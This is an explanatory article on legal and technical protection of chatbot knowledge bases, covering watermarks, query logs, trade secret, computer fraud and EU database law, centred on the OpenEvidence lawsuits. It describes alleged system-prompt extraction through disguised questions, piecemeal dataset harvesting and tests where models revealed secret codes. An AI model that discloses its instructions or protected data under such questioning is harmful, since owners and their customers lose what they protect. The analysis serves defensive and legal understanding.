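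Kwok and colleagues did not rigorously check that their inventions don't match anything real, and they recommend extra safeguards for medical and legal collections. *Towards Copyright Protection for Knowledge Bases of Retrieval-augmented Language Models via Reasoning* (2025) instead marks the steps of an explanation and keeps the final answer correct. For a drug reference, the safest marks can't affect treatment, such as an unusually ordered reference list.

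### What query logs add

Finding a mark in a rival's service shows that the rival has the data, but not how it got there. A subscriber could have copied it through the chatbot, or an employee could have taken the file. The owner also can't check for the mark without a service to query. *Making Theft Useless* (2026) points out that watermarks can't stop a thief from using the data privately. It proposes adulterating a knowledge graph so that a stolen copy is worth little. But a chatbot's answers to subscribers still have to be right, so this doesn't help against someone who copies the answers.

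Query logs can connect the data to an account if the deployer records the account, the time, the identifiers of the retrieved records and the answer for each question. Suppose five planted rows from the pay survey turn up in a rival's product, and each of the firm's 400 customers has a 5% chance of having retrieved any one of them in normal use. If the retrievals are independent, the expected number of innocent customers who retrieved all five is 400 × 0.05⁵, or about 0.0001. A customer who retrieved all five is therefore a strong suspect, though less so if customers in the same industry tend to ask the same questions. If no account retrieved the rows, the data probably left by another route, such as a stolen backup.

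Logs are useful even if the owner has planted nothing. If a rival sells 2,300 of a publisher's 3,000 entries, and one account opened those 2,300 and none of the others, the match is evidence that the rival got the data through that account. If the rival used several accounts, the publisher can compare their combined retrievals with the rival's product, but it first needs a reason to group those accounts. Genuine misprints that reappear in the rival's product can also be evidence of copying, just as planted ones can.

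SentinelRAG's pool of invented records is also large enough to plant different ones for different customers. The publisher would have to choose the records by account before each search. A record that only one customer could retrieve would then identify that customer, unless someone else had obtained their password or bought the answers from them.

An accused customer may argue that the owner edited the logs. The owner can make this argument harder by sending a daily cryptographic fingerprint of the logs to an outside party, because any later change to the logs would produce a different fingerprint. Pharmacists' questions may contain patient details, so the publisher can delete their wording early and keep only the account, the time and the record identifiers, which are enough to show who retrieved what.

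## What does trade secret law require of the owner?

Logs may show which customer took the drug reference, but the publisher still needs a legal claim against that customer. Trade secret law is a natural candidate because it protects the information however it is worded, so a rival can't avoid a claim by paraphrasing. But the publisher has to show that the information was secret and that the rival got it improperly, which is hard when a chatbot gives the information to any customer who asks.

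### The test in the United States and the EU

The main US statute for private claims is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA). Its EU counterpart is Directive 2016/943, which member states implement through their own laws.

| | DTSA | Directive 2016/943 |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Others who could profit from the information don't generally know it and can't readily ascertain it through proper means | People who normally deal with such information don't generally know it and can't readily access it |
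| Value | Independent economic value, actual or potential, from secrecy | Commercial value because it is secret |
| Owner's duty | Reasonable measures to keep it secret | Reasonable steps under the circumstances to keep it secret |
| Wrongful acquisition | Improper means, including theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty of secrecy and electronic espionage | Unauthorised access or copying, or other conduct contrary to honest commercial practices |
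| Lawful acquisition | Reverse engineering, independent derivation and other lawful means | Independent discovery, and study or testing of a product that is public or lawfully held |

Both laws can protect a collection even if its parts are known. The DTSA lists compilations among its examples of trade secrets, and the directive covers information that is secret "as a body". For example, each employer in a pay survey knows its own salaries, but only the survey firm has all of them.

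Independent discovery means a rival may research the same facts for itself. If its pharmacists compile 3,000 doses from official labels, the publisher has no claim, even if the two tables match exactly. Reverse engineering means working out what a fairly obtained product contains or how it was made. Under the DTSA, a company that buys copied data is also liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone obtained the data improperly.

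A contract can restrict reverse engineering, but the two laws treat such restrictions differently. The directive allows a buyer to study a product in their possession only if they have no valid duty to limit what information they acquire from it. Under its preamble, parties can agree to rule out reverse engineering, although other laws may limit that freedom. The DTSA has no such condition on reverse engineering. According to Hrdy's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, a commentary by a Rutgers law professor, some US courts have treated accessing a website in knowing breach of its terms as improper by definition. She leaves open whether a ban on reverse engineering can make it improper where it would otherwise be lawful.

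### What OpenEvidence accused Pathway of doing

US courts have come closest to applying this test to chatbot questions in three lawsuits that OpenEvidence, the medical question-answering company, filed in 2025. The first was against Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor, and its co-founder and chief medical officer, Louis Mullie.

The public could ask OpenEvidence's chatbot two questions a week. Health professionals could ask unlimited questions if they registered with a National Provider Identifier, the number the US government assigns to healthcare providers. According to OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), Mullie registered in September 2024 with the number of a real medical professional in Florida. On 9 November he allegedly sent dozens of messages asking for the system prompt, many disguised as medical questions.

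OpenEvidence listed the measures it had taken to protect the system prompt. Only a handful of employees could see it, and all employees and consultants signed confidentiality agreements. The company also encrypted its code, trained the model to resist extraction and prohibited attempts to bypass its technical protections. After it discovered the messages, it sent Pathway a cease-and-desist letter and blocked accounts that it linked to Pathway.

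The complaint is less definite about what Pathway obtained. It alleges "on information and belief" that Pathway got at least some information about the system prompt, perhaps in fragments over several months. It quotes Mullie's messages but not the chatbot's replies.

### How Pathway defended itself

Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes the events as a single 15-minute chat in which the chatbot disclosed nothing and replied with variations on a message that the question was outside OpenEvidence's scope.

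On trade secrets, Pathway mainly argued that the DTSA requires someone to acquire, disclose or use a secret, and that an attempt isn't enough. That is correct for damages, but the DTSA also lets a court issue an injunction against threatened misappropriation, and OpenEvidence had pleaded both actual and threatened misappropriation. A separate criminal statute punishes attempts to steal trade secrets, but only the government can prosecute under it.

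Pathway Medical also argued that OpenEvidence had not identified its secret. In its complaint, OpenEvidence called the system prompt a "crown jewel" and a "blueprint" but didn't describe its contents, and it had not shown them to the judge even under seal. Pathway Medical pointed out that some companies, such as Anthropic, publish their system prompts, so a court can't assume that every system prompt contains something valuable.

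On the false registration, Pathway replied that Mullie was a licensed Canadian doctor who had no US identifier and had used his real name and email address. It accused OpenEvidence's employees of registering for Pathway's product in the same way. But the DTSA lists misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a trade secret, even if competitors do it too. Pathway also argued that Mullie could have sent the same messages without an account, but at the limit of two questions a week, even 24 messages would have taken 12 weeks.

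Pathway's brief doesn't defend its questions as lawful reverse engineering, although Perko's *Trade Secrets and AI* reports that its motion did. Outside lawyers made that argument. In Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025), the Cornell law professor James Grimmelmann calls the extraction of system prompts "a widely practiced form of AI reverse engineering". Fabio Marino, an intellectual property lawyer, adds that a user with legitimate access who simply asks the right questions could argue there was no misappropriation.

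OpenEvidence likened ordinary testing of a competitor's chatbot to tasting a rival's soda, and extracting the system prompt to sneaking onto the rival's premises for the recipe. But someone who buys the soda may also analyse it in a laboratory to work out the recipe, which is a standard example of lawful reverse engineering. The system prompt is hard to place in this comparison because it stays on the company's servers, like the written recipe, but the product sometimes outputs it when customers ask.

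### How the lawsuits ended

No court ruled on these arguments. Doximity, a network for doctors, announced in August 2025 that it was buying Pathway. On 23 October, OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit without prejudice, so it could sue again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence cited the acquisition and planned to pursue the same allegations in another suit. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, a practitioners' guide, concludes that the case left the key issues unresolved.

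OpenEvidence had already sued Doximity in June 2025. *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection* lists claims under the DTSA, the federal computer fraud statute and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The alleged conduct was closer to piecemeal extraction than in the Pathway case. According to Beck Reed Riden's *ChatGPT 5 and the Next Frontier in Trade Secret Law*, OpenEvidence accused Doximity's executives of posing as doctors, asking for the chatbot's "secret code", and systematically repeating questions to build a question-and-answer dataset.

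Doximity asked the court to dismiss the case in September 2025. By November, two of OpenEvidence's rivals were accusing it of using the courts for a campaign of "deceit, harassment and defamation", according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025).

*醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language report based on coverage by Fierce Healthcare, gives the fullest account of what followed. OpenEvidence dropped its trade secret claim but continued with claims for computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment, which seeks to recover a benefit someone has unfairly gained. In January 2026, Judge Richard Stearns let those claims and Doximity's counterclaims go ahead, deciding only that the allegations would support the claims if they were true.

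OpenEvidence and Doximity reached a settlement in principle in mid-October 2026, while they were still exchanging evidence and OpenEvidence faced a deadline to hand over important messages. They asked the court to dismiss all claims permanently. *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) also reports the settlement. OpenEvidence had settled its third suit, against Veracity Health, a year earlier, according to *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (Bloomberg Law, 2025).

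The three suits therefore produced no decision on whether a system prompt can be a trade secret, whether asking a model for it is improper, or whether a company takes anything secret when it builds a dataset from a chatbot's answers. OpenEvidence dropped its trade secret claim, so it didn't have to identify its secret or prove that Doximity had acquired it.

### Computer fraud claims

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) penalises people who obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding the access they have. An owner who sues under it doesn't need to prove that the information was secret.

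The CFAA applies more readily to someone who uses false credentials than to someone who asks too many questions. In *Van Buren* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a police database in return for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database even though his purpose was improper. Likewise, a pharmacist with a genuine account probably doesn't violate the CFAA by asking about all 3,000 drugs, because she is allowed to open every entry.

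Breaking a website's terms also can't establish liability by itself. Pathway Medical cites *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reached that conclusion. But the court still found Power Ventures liable for continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. OpenEvidence similarly sent a letter and blocked accounts, and it alleged that Pathway tried to get in again afterwards.

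Pathway relied more heavily on *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a Ninth Circuit case about copying public profiles. The court reasoned that the public parts of a website have no limits on access, so there is no authorisation to exceed. That reasoning is a weaker defence for someone who used an account that required a professional's ID number. Neither Ninth Circuit decision binds the Massachusetts court that heard the case.

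A private CFAA claim usually also requires a loss of at least $5,000. OpenEvidence counted the cost of investigating and blocking the accounts toward that amount. Pathway objected that its questions had not damaged any system, and cited the Supreme Court's remark in *Van Buren* that the statute focuses on technological harm. The CFAA's definition of loss includes the cost of responding to an offence, so it supports OpenEvidence if Pathway's conduct was an offence.

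If a pharmacist sends an AI agent to question the drug reference, the publisher may struggle to bring a CFAA claim against the agent's developer. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted an order that had barred Perplexity's AI browser from Amazon's website. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court held on the facts before it that the user, not the AI tool, "accesses" the site. This reasoning doesn't protect a rival that runs its own agent, because the rival is then the user.

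State law may offer broader protection. Bloomberg Law's *Celebrity Birthday Data-Theft Claim Advances in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that a website could proceed with a data-copying claim under California's computer fraud statute because it alleged that a competitor had bypassed technical measures.

OpenEvidence also accused Pathway Medical of circumventing a technical lock on copyrighted work, which the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids. Pathway replied by citing a 2024 report in which the US Copyright Office found that this rule doesn't prevent researchers from testing AI safeguards with adversarial prompts.

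### When many public answers add up to a secret

A case about insurance quotes is more useful to a drug publisher worried about piecemeal extraction. Compulife sold access to a database of life insurance premiums and ran a free website where anyone could request a quote. A programmer working for its competitors used software to request quotes for every combination of personal details in two US ZIP codes and collected more than 43 million quotes.

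In *Compulife v. Newman*, the trial judge found that the database was a trade secret but that the defendants had not misappropriated it, because each quote was available to the public. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, rejected that reasoning in 2020.

1. A single quote may not be secret, but taking enough quotes "must amount to misappropriation of the underlying secret at some point". Otherwise the law would give compilations no real protection.
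2. Compulife had let the public request as many quotes as a person could manage. That did not necessarily give anyone permission to use software to collect an amount that no person could.

The court compared the second step with *duPont v. Christopher* (1970), in which a photographer photographed the layout of an unfinished chemical plant from the air. The plant was visible from above, but the court in that case held that photographing it could still be an improper way to learn the secret process.

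In 2020, the Eleventh Circuit sent the case back without finding the defendants liable. The trial court had to decide whether they had taken enough data and whether their method was improper. It ruled for Compulife, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld the trade secret ruling in 2024. The copied data covered only two ZIP codes, so a defendant can be liable without taking the whole collection.

### Would the same reasoning protect a chatbot's data?

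*Compulife* resembles piecemeal extraction from a chatbot because the quotes were answers to separate requests, and the defendants never broke into the place where Compulife stored the database. A rival that obtained 2,300 of 3,000 doses would have most of the compilation, regardless of how the model worded them.

The comparison with human effort works less well, because many valuable collections are small. At one question a minute, a person could ask about all 3,000 drugs in 50 hours, which is under two weeks of full-time work. The roughly 690,000 questions projected for a large research collection would take one person 11,500 hours, or about five and a half years. *Compulife* therefore gives stronger support to the owners of large collections, which are already harder to copy.

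The human standard may also become outdated. In Bloomberg Law's report on the Pathway suit, law professor Eric Goldman notes that aerial photography was an expensive way to see a building site in 1970, but anyone can now use Google Earth. If customers routinely send AI agents to ask hundreds of questions, a court may find it harder to treat automated questioning as improper.

A deployer can rely less on the human standard by stating its own limit. If the publisher's terms allow 50 questions a day and forbid compiling the answers, a rival that opens 24 accounts to evade the cap has probably misled the publisher as well as asked too many questions. A subscriber could still get every entry in 60 days without exceeding the cap, and *Compulife* offers little help against someone working at a pace the publisher has approved.

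The publisher must also show that its collection is secret, as Compulife had already done for its own at trial. Thousands of pharmacists can read the drug reference, and most of its doses appear on official labels. The pay-survey firm has a better case because nobody can look up its combined figures elsewhere. The appeals court in *Compulife* did not have to consider a product that lets paying customers see any entry and has a public index of the entries.

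Hrdy suggests that courts might extend *Compulife* to requests for a system prompt. The connection is weaker because a system prompt is one text, which a person can extract by hand if the model will output it. The second step of the court's reasoning would then not apply. The owner could still bring a claim based on false credentials or deliberate deception.

### Does secrecy survive if the model discloses the data?

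The argument against trade secret status is that a customer who gets information by asking for it hasn't had to overcome any protection. Most of the models in the Nevan test revealed their secret code, often after a single message. If a competitor can extract information this way from a product on open sale, the information looks readily ascertainable. Bloomberg Law quotes Hrdy as saying that banning reverse engineering of an AI product doesn't help if the product is then released to the public, since "it's still easy to ascertain". Grimmelmann also doubts that most system prompts have much value as secrets, because they are "a really thin layer of instructions" on top of someone else's model.

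The case for secrecy starts from the wording of the DTSA, which requires only reasonable measures. An owner doesn't lose a secret merely because a determined thief could get it. Hrdy points out that courts have let software companies keep trade secret protection for their source code after selling millions of copies of their programs, because customers received the programs only in a form that was hard to convert back to source code. Goldman expects a court to decide eventually that a model's owner "did enough, even though someone can cleverly get around" its defences.

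One extraction also doesn't make information generally known. If a rival obtains the system prompt and keeps it to itself, other competitors still don't have it. That changes once someone posts the text on GitHub, where anyone in the industry can read it. The owner may still have a claim against the person who extracted it improperly, but people who later learn it innocently from a widely read page are much harder to pursue.

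The two sides disagree mainly about the phrase "through proper means". Information is readily ascertainable only if people can get it by proper means. The ease of asking a model to disclose its instructions may therefore destroy the secret if asking is a form of reverse engineering, but not if asking is improper. The statute doesn't settle the question, and the OpenEvidence cases ended before a court could.

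Under either view, it should matter how hard it is to extract the secret from the model. An owner whose model resists hundreds of varied attempts can argue that the secret isn't readily ascertainable and that anyone who got it must have used unusual methods. Both arguments are weak if the model prints its system prompt in response to a plain request, particularly if the owner could have discovered this by testing before launch.

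The publisher can't claim that data is secret from the customers it sells that data to, such as a pharmacist who pays to learn the dose of Tarbexol. Showing customers a secret wouldn't destroy it if they owed the publisher a duty of confidence, but Hrdy thinks that courts are unlikely to find such a duty in standard terms that nobody negotiates. The publisher's best claim is therefore that the collection as a whole is secret, and that it released entries only one at a time and within limits. This claim is plausible for a pay survey sold to 400 companies under signed contracts, but much weaker for a reference that anyone can subscribe to and copy at leisure.

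### What an owner can show as reasonable measures

The DTSA and the directive don't list the measures an owner must take. Some of the usual recommendations have support in statutes or court decisions, while others rest on lawyers' advice.

| Measure | Support |
|---|---|
| Staff confidentiality agreements and access only for those who need it | Court decisions. The federal appeals court for Massachusetts and the state's highest court both consider the steps an owner took to protect its information. |
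| Terms of use | Mixed. Some courts treat a knowing breach as evidence of improper means, but standard terms may not create a duty of confidence. |
| Verified accounts | The DTSA's text, which makes misrepresentation an improper means. How thoroughly to check identities is a matter of advice. |
| Caps on questions and other technical limits | Mostly advice. *Compulife* supports treating automated collection on a huge scale as improper, but doesn't require owners to set a cap. |
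| Query logs | Advice. Their main legal use is as evidence. |
| Blocking accounts and demanding that a user stop | *Power Ventures* for computer fraud claims, and advice for trade secret claims. |
| Fixing known leaks | Advice, although it follows naturally from a duty to take reasonable measures. |

Terms of use work best if customers have to accept them. Pathway Medical argued that OpenEvidence's terms were unenforceable because unregistered visitors never had to click to agree. The argument wouldn't apply to Mullie if, as OpenEvidence alleged, he registered and accepted the terms when he did so. A deployer can avoid this dispute by requiring every user to tick a box to accept the terms, and by recording when they did so and which version they saw. The terms should state plainly that customers may not compile the answers into a dataset or try to extract the source text. They also support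 a claim for breach of contract, which doesn't depend on secrecy.

Perko advises owners to combine terms with detailed logs and limits on the rate of questions, since terms alone may not satisfy a court. She also recommends documenting each suspicious incident when it happens. Her article acknowledges drafting help from GPT-5. Beck Reed Riden similarly recommends filters, rate limits and monitoring. Neither cites a decision in which a chatbot's owner won or lost because of these measures.

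Advice can still influence a court, because what counts as reasonable depends partly on what careful companies do. Agatha Liu, a lawyer interviewed by Bloomberg Law, expects that developers will have to keep up with best practice. A deployer would struggle to call its measures reasonable if it uploaded a paid dataset to a chatbot after the platform had warned that users can download files, or if it learned of a leak and left the file in place for months.

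An owner must also be able to say exactly what its secret is. Courts in Massachusetts expect a description "with clarity that can be understood by a lay person", according to a decision that Pathway Medical quotes. A collection is easier to describe this way than a system prompt. The pay-survey firm can keep dated copies of its tables, mark which columns come from confidential submissions, and show which figures are unavailable in public sources. If it later sues, it can file the tables under seal and compare them, row by row, with its logs of what the customer retrieved.

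## What do database rights protect?

A publisher that can't show its collection was secret may still have a claim in the European Union, where a separate right protects the investment behind a database even if anyone can buy access to the contents. Lawyers call it the sui generis ("of its own kind") database right because it is neither copyright nor a trade secret. *Directive 96/9/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1996) created it. Sganga (2023), in *Sui Generis Protection of Non-creative Databases*, describes the right as a worldwide novelty, and the United States has never adopted such a right.

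### Who has the right, and for how long

Under the directive, a database is a systematically arranged collection of independent works, data or other materials that users can access one by one. A table of drug doses easily fits this definition, and the search index behind a chatbot may fit too. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) suggests that a structured store of embeddings can qualify if its maker has invested enough in the contents.

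The right belongs to the maker, meaning whoever took the initiative and the financial risk. The maker must be an EU national or resident, or a company formed under a member state's law and based in the EU. If only its registered office is in the EU, the company also needs a continuing link to a member state's economy. A publisher established only in the United States therefore doesn't qualify, even if it has many customers in Europe.

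Protection is automatic and lasts 15 years from the 1 January after the maker completes the database. If the maker publishes the database within that period, the 15 years run from the 1 January after publication instead. For example, if a firm completes and publishes a pay survey in March 2026, its right lasts until 1 January 2042. A substantial new investment in the contents starts a new period for the resulting database, so a firm that surveys employers again every year can keep renewing its protection.

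### Collecting data counts, but creating it doesn't

To have the right, a database's maker must show a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting its contents. The EU's highest court, now called the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), explained this test in *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* and three cases about football fixtures. In the first case, the organiser of British horse racing had sued a bookmaker for putting race information from the organiser's database online.

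According to the court's summary of the four judgments (2004), money spent finding and collecting existing material counts toward protection, but money spent creating the material does not. The Horseracing Board had spent its money deciding when and where each race took place and which horses ran. The data William Hill used had cost the board nothing beyond that, so it was not a substantial part of the database. The football leagues lost for a similar reason, since listing the matches takes little extra work once a league has decided when its teams play.

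This distinction affects the kinds of data that companies put in chatbots:

| Collection | Investment that probably counts | Investment that probably doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Drug reference | Gathering doses from official labels and checking them | Research to set new doses |
| Pay survey | Getting salaries from employers and checking them | Possibly, calculating medians from those salaries |
| Airline timetable | Any separate work on checking and organising the data | Deciding when to fly |

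The pay survey's medians are the hardest to classify. The firm collected the salaries, but the medians didn't exist until the firm calculated them. A rival could argue that the firm created the medians, and the firm could reply that they present the salaries it collected. The firm would have a simpler case if the rival took the salaries themselves.

A collection can qualify even if its contents are official and public. The CJEU held this in *Apis v Lakorda* (2009), a dispute between two Bulgarian publishers of legal databases. The drug reference can therefore qualify even though its doses come from public labels, a fact that made it hard to protect as a trade secret.

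The cost of preparing data for a chatbot might also count as investment. In *CV-Online Latvia v Melons* (2021), the CJEU explained that investment in presentation includes organising the contents so that users can access them individually. Splitting a collection into chunks and indexing them serves that purpose, although the directive doesn't protect the software that does it.

Under the EU's Data Act, the right has not applied since 12 September 2025 to data generated by or obtained from connected products or related services within the Act's scope. A company that sells answers based on sensor readings from customers' tractors therefore needs another form of protection for those readings, such as a contract.

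### What counts as taking the data

The owner can stop other people from extracting or re-utilising the whole database or a substantial part of it. Extraction means transferring contents to another medium, permanently or temporarily. Re-utilisation means making them available to the public, for example by selling copies or putting them online.

Extraction doesn't require copying a file. In *Directmedia*, a German university had spent €34,900 on a project that produced a list of the 1,100 most important German poems from 1730 to 1900. A publisher used the list as a guide for a CD-ROM of 1,000 poems. The publisher assessed each of the university's choices, left some out, added others and took the texts from its own archive. The CD-ROM still included 856 poems on the university's list.

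The CJEU held that copying items from a database by hand can be extraction, just as downloading them can, even if the person copying assesses each item first, according to its summary, *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-304/07* (2008). However, an owner who sells access can't stop customers from consulting the database for information. Customers need further permission only if displaying the data transfers a substantial part of it to another medium.

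A temporary transfer of data can count as extraction, and in *Apis* the CJEU gave storage in a computer's working memory as an example. The court also held that extraction doesn't depend on why someone took the data, how they changed it or whether they organised it differently.

A part of a database can be substantial in quantity or in quality. The court assesses quantity by comparing the amount taken with the owner's whole database, and quality by how much the owner invested in obtaining, checking or presenting that part. Apis accused its rival of taking 2,516 unpublished court decisions, and the CJEU explained that even a tiny share of a database can be substantial if collecting it required a large investment. The test does not depend on the information's value to users or the size of the rival's database.

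How an owner divides its product can also affect what share counts as copied. If the drug publisher sells its 3,000 entries in ten parts and a customer copies all 300 entries in one part, the customer has copied 10% of the whole reference but 100% of that part. Under *Apis*, the court compares the copying with the part only if the part would qualify for protection by itself. Selling it separately isn't enough, so the publisher should keep records of what it spent on each part.

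Article 7(5) of the European Union directive prohibits the repeated and systematic extraction of insubstantial parts of a database if this conflicts with the database's normal exploitation or unreasonably harms the maker's legitimate interests. In the horse-racing case, the CJEU considered whether the combined extractions rebuilt a substantial part of the database and seriously harmed the maker's investment. William Hill had taken a little data for every race, but it could never have rebuilt a substantial part of the database this way, so it won on this point too.

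Under Article 8, the maker of a protected, publicly available database can't stop a lawful user from taking insubstantial parts of it for any purpose. Article 15 voids any contract term to the contrary. If a user has permission to use only part of the database, this freedom covers only that part. The user still may not interfere with the database's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm its maker.

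### Whether the copying threatens the owner's income

A rival can also exploit a database by passing its own users' searches on to it, without copying much of the data itself. Innoweb ran a site that searched several car-advert websites at once and sent about 100,000 searches a day to one of them, AutoTrack. The site offered essentially the same search functions as AutoTrack, passed on each query in real time and displayed the results in its own format. According to SCL's *Database Right* (2013), the CJEU held that such a service re-utilises the whole database or a substantial part of it.

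A company could do much the same to the drug publisher by running its own chatbot, sending each customer's question to the publisher's chatbot and displaying the answer under its own name. The *Innoweb* ruling suggests that this could infringe the database right even if each customer looked up only one dose. A court would still have to decide whether a chatbot offers the same kind of search as a website's search form.

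In *CV-Online*, a rival regularly indexed a Latvian job site and kept a copy. It let people search the adverts and linked the results to the original pages. The CJEU held that this was extraction and re-utilisation, but that the site's owner could prohibit it only if it put at risk the owner's chance of recovering its investment. National courts must balance that risk against the interests of users and of competitors who want to build new products from the information.

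The *CV-Online* ruling makes the right less absolute than the directive's wording suggests. A search service that sends customers to the original site might do the site's owner little harm. A rival chatbot that answers the same questions for less gives customers a reason to cancel their subscriptions to the original, so the chatbot's owner would find it much harder to argue that the site owner's investment is safe.

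### A subscriber who rebuilds 60% of a collection

Suppose a pay-survey firm in Dublin has gathered 100,000 salary records from employers. A subscriber uses software to ask the firm's chatbot about one job after another until it has 60,000 of the records. The subscriber then uses them to launch a competing survey. In tests, automated attackers have extracted a similar share of much smaller collections.

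1. The firm is an EU company, and the cost of collecting and checking the salaries counts as investment. If that cost was substantial, the firm has the database right.
2. The subscriber transferred the data to another medium when it saved the answers. It also made the data available to the public by selling access to it.
3. Each record is only 0.001% of the collection, but the requests were repeated and systematic, and together they rebuilt 60% of it. The CJEU has not set a percentage for a substantial part, but 60% is very likely enough.
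4. The competing survey could take customers from the firm, so it threatens the firm's chance of recovering its investment.

The firm therefore has a strong claim. The subscriber's having paid for access is no defense, because the right still applies when the owner has made the database available to customers. The subscriber could lawfully consult each answer, but it had no permission to rebuild the collection from them.

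The claim would be weaker if the subscriber had asked the chatbot about the same 500 jobs every day, because it would have obtained only 0.5% of the records despite sending many questions. The subscriber would be free to take those records as an insubstantial part of the database, unless they had needed an unusually large investment.

The case would also be less clear if the subscriber had kept the 60,000 records for its own research. This would still be extraction under *Apis*, but under *CV-Online* the firm would have to show a risk to its investment. The firm might point to the price it charges for a full copy, which the subscriber avoided paying.

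The firm would also have to prove that the records came from its database. Under *Apis*, a court can treat distinctive features that appear in both databases as evidence of copying, unless something else explains them, such as a shared source. Information from non-public sources that appears in both can also be evidence, but isn't enough by itself because the rival might have used the same sources. The firm's query logs would help rule that out.

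### Do paraphrased facts count?

Taking figures such as the median salary for engineers in Leeds from a chatbot's paraphrased answers is probably extraction. In *Directmedia*, the publisher copied the selection of poems rather than their texts, and in *Apis* the CJEU ruled that changing the contents doesn't prevent a finding of extraction.

The objection to this is that the directive doesn't give anyone ownership of the facts themselves. A customer may learn the median from the chatbot and use it in a negotiation, and a rival may collect the same salaries from employers independently. But a rival that systematically takes the figures from the firm's answers is using the results of the firm's work, even if the answers are rephrased.

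The CJEU has yet to decide how extraction applies when the chatbot's answer contains something that wasn't in the database. If a user asks for the average of 100 salaries, the answer is a new figure that may not match any record. The firm could argue that the user took the results of its investment, and the user could reply that no record moved to another medium.

The size of the part taken can also be unclear. Suppose each of 100,000 salary records has ten fields, and the subscriber gets only the base salary from 60,000 of them. The subscriber then has data from 60% of the records but only 6% of the values. A court could consider both percentages, and could also find the base salaries substantial because they were the most expensive part to collect.

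The Dutch court in *Innoweb* asked the CJEU several questions about repeated extraction, but SCL reports that the CJEU did not answer them because it had already found an infringement on other grounds. One was whether small parts supplied to separate users add up to a substantial part. If one company controls 24 accounts, a court can reasonably attribute all their questions to that company, but if 24 independent customers each take 2.5% and sell it to the same buyer, it is less clear who carried out the repeated and systematic extraction.

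Whether a firm may limit how many questions customers ask is also unsettled. A contract term that bans customers from saving even a single answer would conflict with their right to take insubstantial parts of the database. A cap of 50 questions a day slows them down but still lets them use that right. The cap is easier to defend if the firm sets it well above what ordinary customers need.

### Recent European rulings on AI

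Recent cases have focused on an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of data to find information such as patterns and trends. Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, anyone with lawful access may copy or extract data for this purpose unless the owner has reserved that right. The exception also applies to the database right, so a subscriber might use it to defend asking an automated series of questions.

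In Denmark, the rental site BoligPortal sued ReData, a company that automatically collected its listings and sold information based on them. BoligPortal proved the copying by publishing fake data on its site, according to Hogan Lovells' *BoligPortal A/S v. ReData A/S*. In October 2025, a court ordered ReData to stop collecting and using the data but refused to order it to delete what it already had. The court found that BoligPortal's investment qualified for the database right and that a statement on its website had validly excluded data mining.

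An appeal court overturned that preliminary order on 12 May 2026. Taylor Wessing's *AI & Copyright Case Tracker* reports that the appeal judges did not consider BoligPortal's opt-out statement machine-readable, because the company had written it in ordinary language on a web page. BoligPortal therefore lost the order, although it had planted data to prove the copying and had persuaded the first court that its database qualified. Hogan Lovells' *BoligPortal A/S v. ReData A/S (Danish Eastern High Court)* lists a further appeal as pending.

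Other courts have also been strict about opt-outs. According to Taylor Wessing, an Amsterdam court ruled in 2024 on publishers' copyright and database claims over an AI service that summarised news articles. The court found that exceptions, including the one for data mining, justified the use. The publishers had tried to opt out with a robots.txt file, which tells automated visitors what they may access, but the court held the opt-out invalid because it excluded only certain AI bots. In a December 2025 copyright case about AI training data, a Hamburg appeal court required an opt-out that software could read and act on.

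These rulings concern content on public websites. For a chatbot that requires a login, the preamble to the 2019 directive indicates that owners can also reserve their rights in a contract. The pay-survey firm should do this in its subscription terms and put a machine-readable notice on any public pages. Even without an opt-out, the exception covers only copying and extraction for data mining, so it doesn't allow the subscriber to sell the records.

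The CJEU's first case about a chatbot's answers, *Like Company v. Google*, concerns a right other than the database right. A Hungarian publisher complained that Google's chatbot had reproduced parts of its articles. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* explains that the facts suggest retrieval-augmented generation, because the chatbot appears to have searched for the article and summarised what it found.

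An Advocate General, who advises the CJEU, concluded on 3 November 2026 that reusing press publications in this way may infringe press publishers' rights, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. The opinion doesn't bind the CJEU, which has yet to rule. The case may clarify when a chatbot's summary reproduces its source, but it won't settle what counts as a substantial part of a database.

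### When the owner has only a contract

A company with neither copyright nor the database right can still use a contract to restrict what its customers do with its data. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the airline had sued a price-comparison site that collected its flight data automatically. Dutch judges had found no substantial investment that would give Ryanair the database right. The CJEU held that the directive's guarantees for lawful users don't apply to an unprotected database, so Ryanair could limit use of its data by contract, subject to national law.

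An owner without the database right may therefore be able to impose stricter terms on its customers than an owner who has it. But a contract binds only the people who accept it. If a subscriber breaks the contract and passes the data to another company, the owner can sue the subscriber but may have no claim against the other company. An owner who has the database right can enforce it against both.

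The United States relies much more on contracts. In *Feist* (1991), the telephone-directory case, the Supreme Court held that copyright doesn't protect facts, however much work went into collecting them. In a collection of facts, it protects only an original selection or arrangement. The publisher might own the wording of its clinical advice, but anyone can copy its doses without infringing copyright.

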